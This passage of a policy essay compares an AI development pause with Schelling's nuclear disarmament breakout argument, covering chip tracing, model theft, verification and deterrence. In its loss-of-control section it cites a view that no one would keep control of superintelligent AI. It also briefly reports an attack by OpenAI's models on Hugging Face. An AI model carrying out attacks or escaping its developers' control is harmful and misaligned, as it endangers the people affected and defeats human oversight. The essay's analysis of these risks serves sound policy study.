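In AI, compute would probably grow during a pause, and much of the know-how is in code and trained models, which would remain usable. Some researchers would leave the field, but existing models could do part of their work. Ten years into an abolition treaty, quick breakout would probably be harder than at the start, while ten years into an AI pause it might be much easier. This difference strengthens the breakout argument against an AI pause more than any other.

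Governments could change this difference. In Gan's model, if compute stopped growing at the start of the pause, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink. But there would be fewer chips for everyone, including customers who only wanted to use existing models.

### What inspectors could find

Frontier training is harder to hide than the plutonium for a bomb, which would fit in Schelling's refrigerator, because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* compares the largest data centers to small cities and reports the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report that verification equipment might add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center.

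The missing 1.5 percent of chips would matter much less than the same share of a nuclear stockpile. One percent of Russia's weapons plutonium is enough for more than 100 bombs, each as destructive as one made from the declared stock. A small share of the world's chips could support only a slow program. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 1.5 percent of the chips would give about 12 percent of the speed possible with all of them. If inspectors tracked all new chips, the hidden stock would not grow.

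Kokotajlo argues that a covert project could not keep up with the open ones. This is convincing while the open projects continue, but during a full pause even a slow covert project would eventually pass them. The difference in hardware therefore weakens the breakout argument against pausing AI, but less so the longer a pause lasts.

The breakout argument is stronger for software than for nuclear material because software can be copied. Inspectors can account for plutonium because any kilogram that is diverted goes missing from its original location, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Parrack warns that China or another state could erase much or all of the American lead "overnight" by stealing models or the methods for making them. Gan's model also suggests that the spread of ideas matters more than the follower's own work. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a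 quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. An AI agreement would depend on guarding files as well as counting chips, and nuclear inspectors have little experience verifying that nobody has copied a secret.

### A winner that may lose control

Schelling assumed that the first state to rebuild nuclear weapons would control them. The AI Futures Project does not expect anyone, including the winning company, to keep effective control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues. If that is right, breaking out of an AI agreement differs from getting the first bomb because the violator would also be in danger from the AI it built.

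Gan's example assumes a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if one country advances alone. If that risk were above 34 percent and the other inputs stayed the same, cheating would be worth less than cooperating, even without monitoring. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, so countries could keep to a pause if they trusted each other enough to do the same.

But the same danger makes it harder to threaten a violator. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those from the rest of the model, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, and the follower can foresee this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

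On balance, this difference weakens the AI argument, but only if governments believe in the danger. Evidence of that danger has grown. Amodei cites the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face as one of two reasons he came to favor slowing down. Yet he still thinks careful developers can build AI safely, and a government that thought the same about its own developers might consider a breakout worth the risk.

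### Chips with customers

Nuclear weapons have no civilian buyers, and a power reactor alone cannot make one. AI is much closer to the chemical industry, in which the same equipment can serve lawful and unlawful purposes. A chip used to answer customers' questions can also help train a stronger model.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of what their chips do, and then limit research on stronger models to 15 percent of compute. In their example, a company goes from using 64 percent of its compute for such research and 19 percent for customers to using 19 percent for research and 51 percent for customers. They estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

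Revenue from customers would make such a slowdown easier for companies to bear, but it would also keep funding more chips that could be used in a later rush or a violation. A disarmed state, by contrast, would have to fund idle bomb factories from taxes, and legislators would be tempted to close them. Civilian demand therefore strengthens both the overhang and the breakout arguments for AI. It also provides a partial safeguard, since a company or country that violated an agreement would risk losing its foreign customers and its chip supply.

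### A pause would not be a zero

A pause in frontier AI would leave every country with the models it already had, so it would be more like freezing nuclear arsenals than abolishing them. A small secret gain, like Kahn's hidden warheads, is worth much less against a rival that is already strong. Parrack estimates that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to assign several AI defenders to each Chinese AI attacker.

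The countries in an AI pause would also still have their armies and, in several cases, their nuclear weapons. A country that discovered a violation could threaten force without first rearming, although bombing the data centers of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Schelling's disarmed states would have no comparable protection against the first to rearm, so the breakout argument is considerably weaker against an AI pause.

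How long nuclear weapons would protect the countries that keep to an agreement to pause AI depends on what the next models can do. Scher and colleagues warn that some capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and encourage countries to strike first. If a violator's AI could find submarines or disable an enemy's communications, the countries that had kept to the agreement would lose that protection, and their position would be much closer to the one Schelling described.
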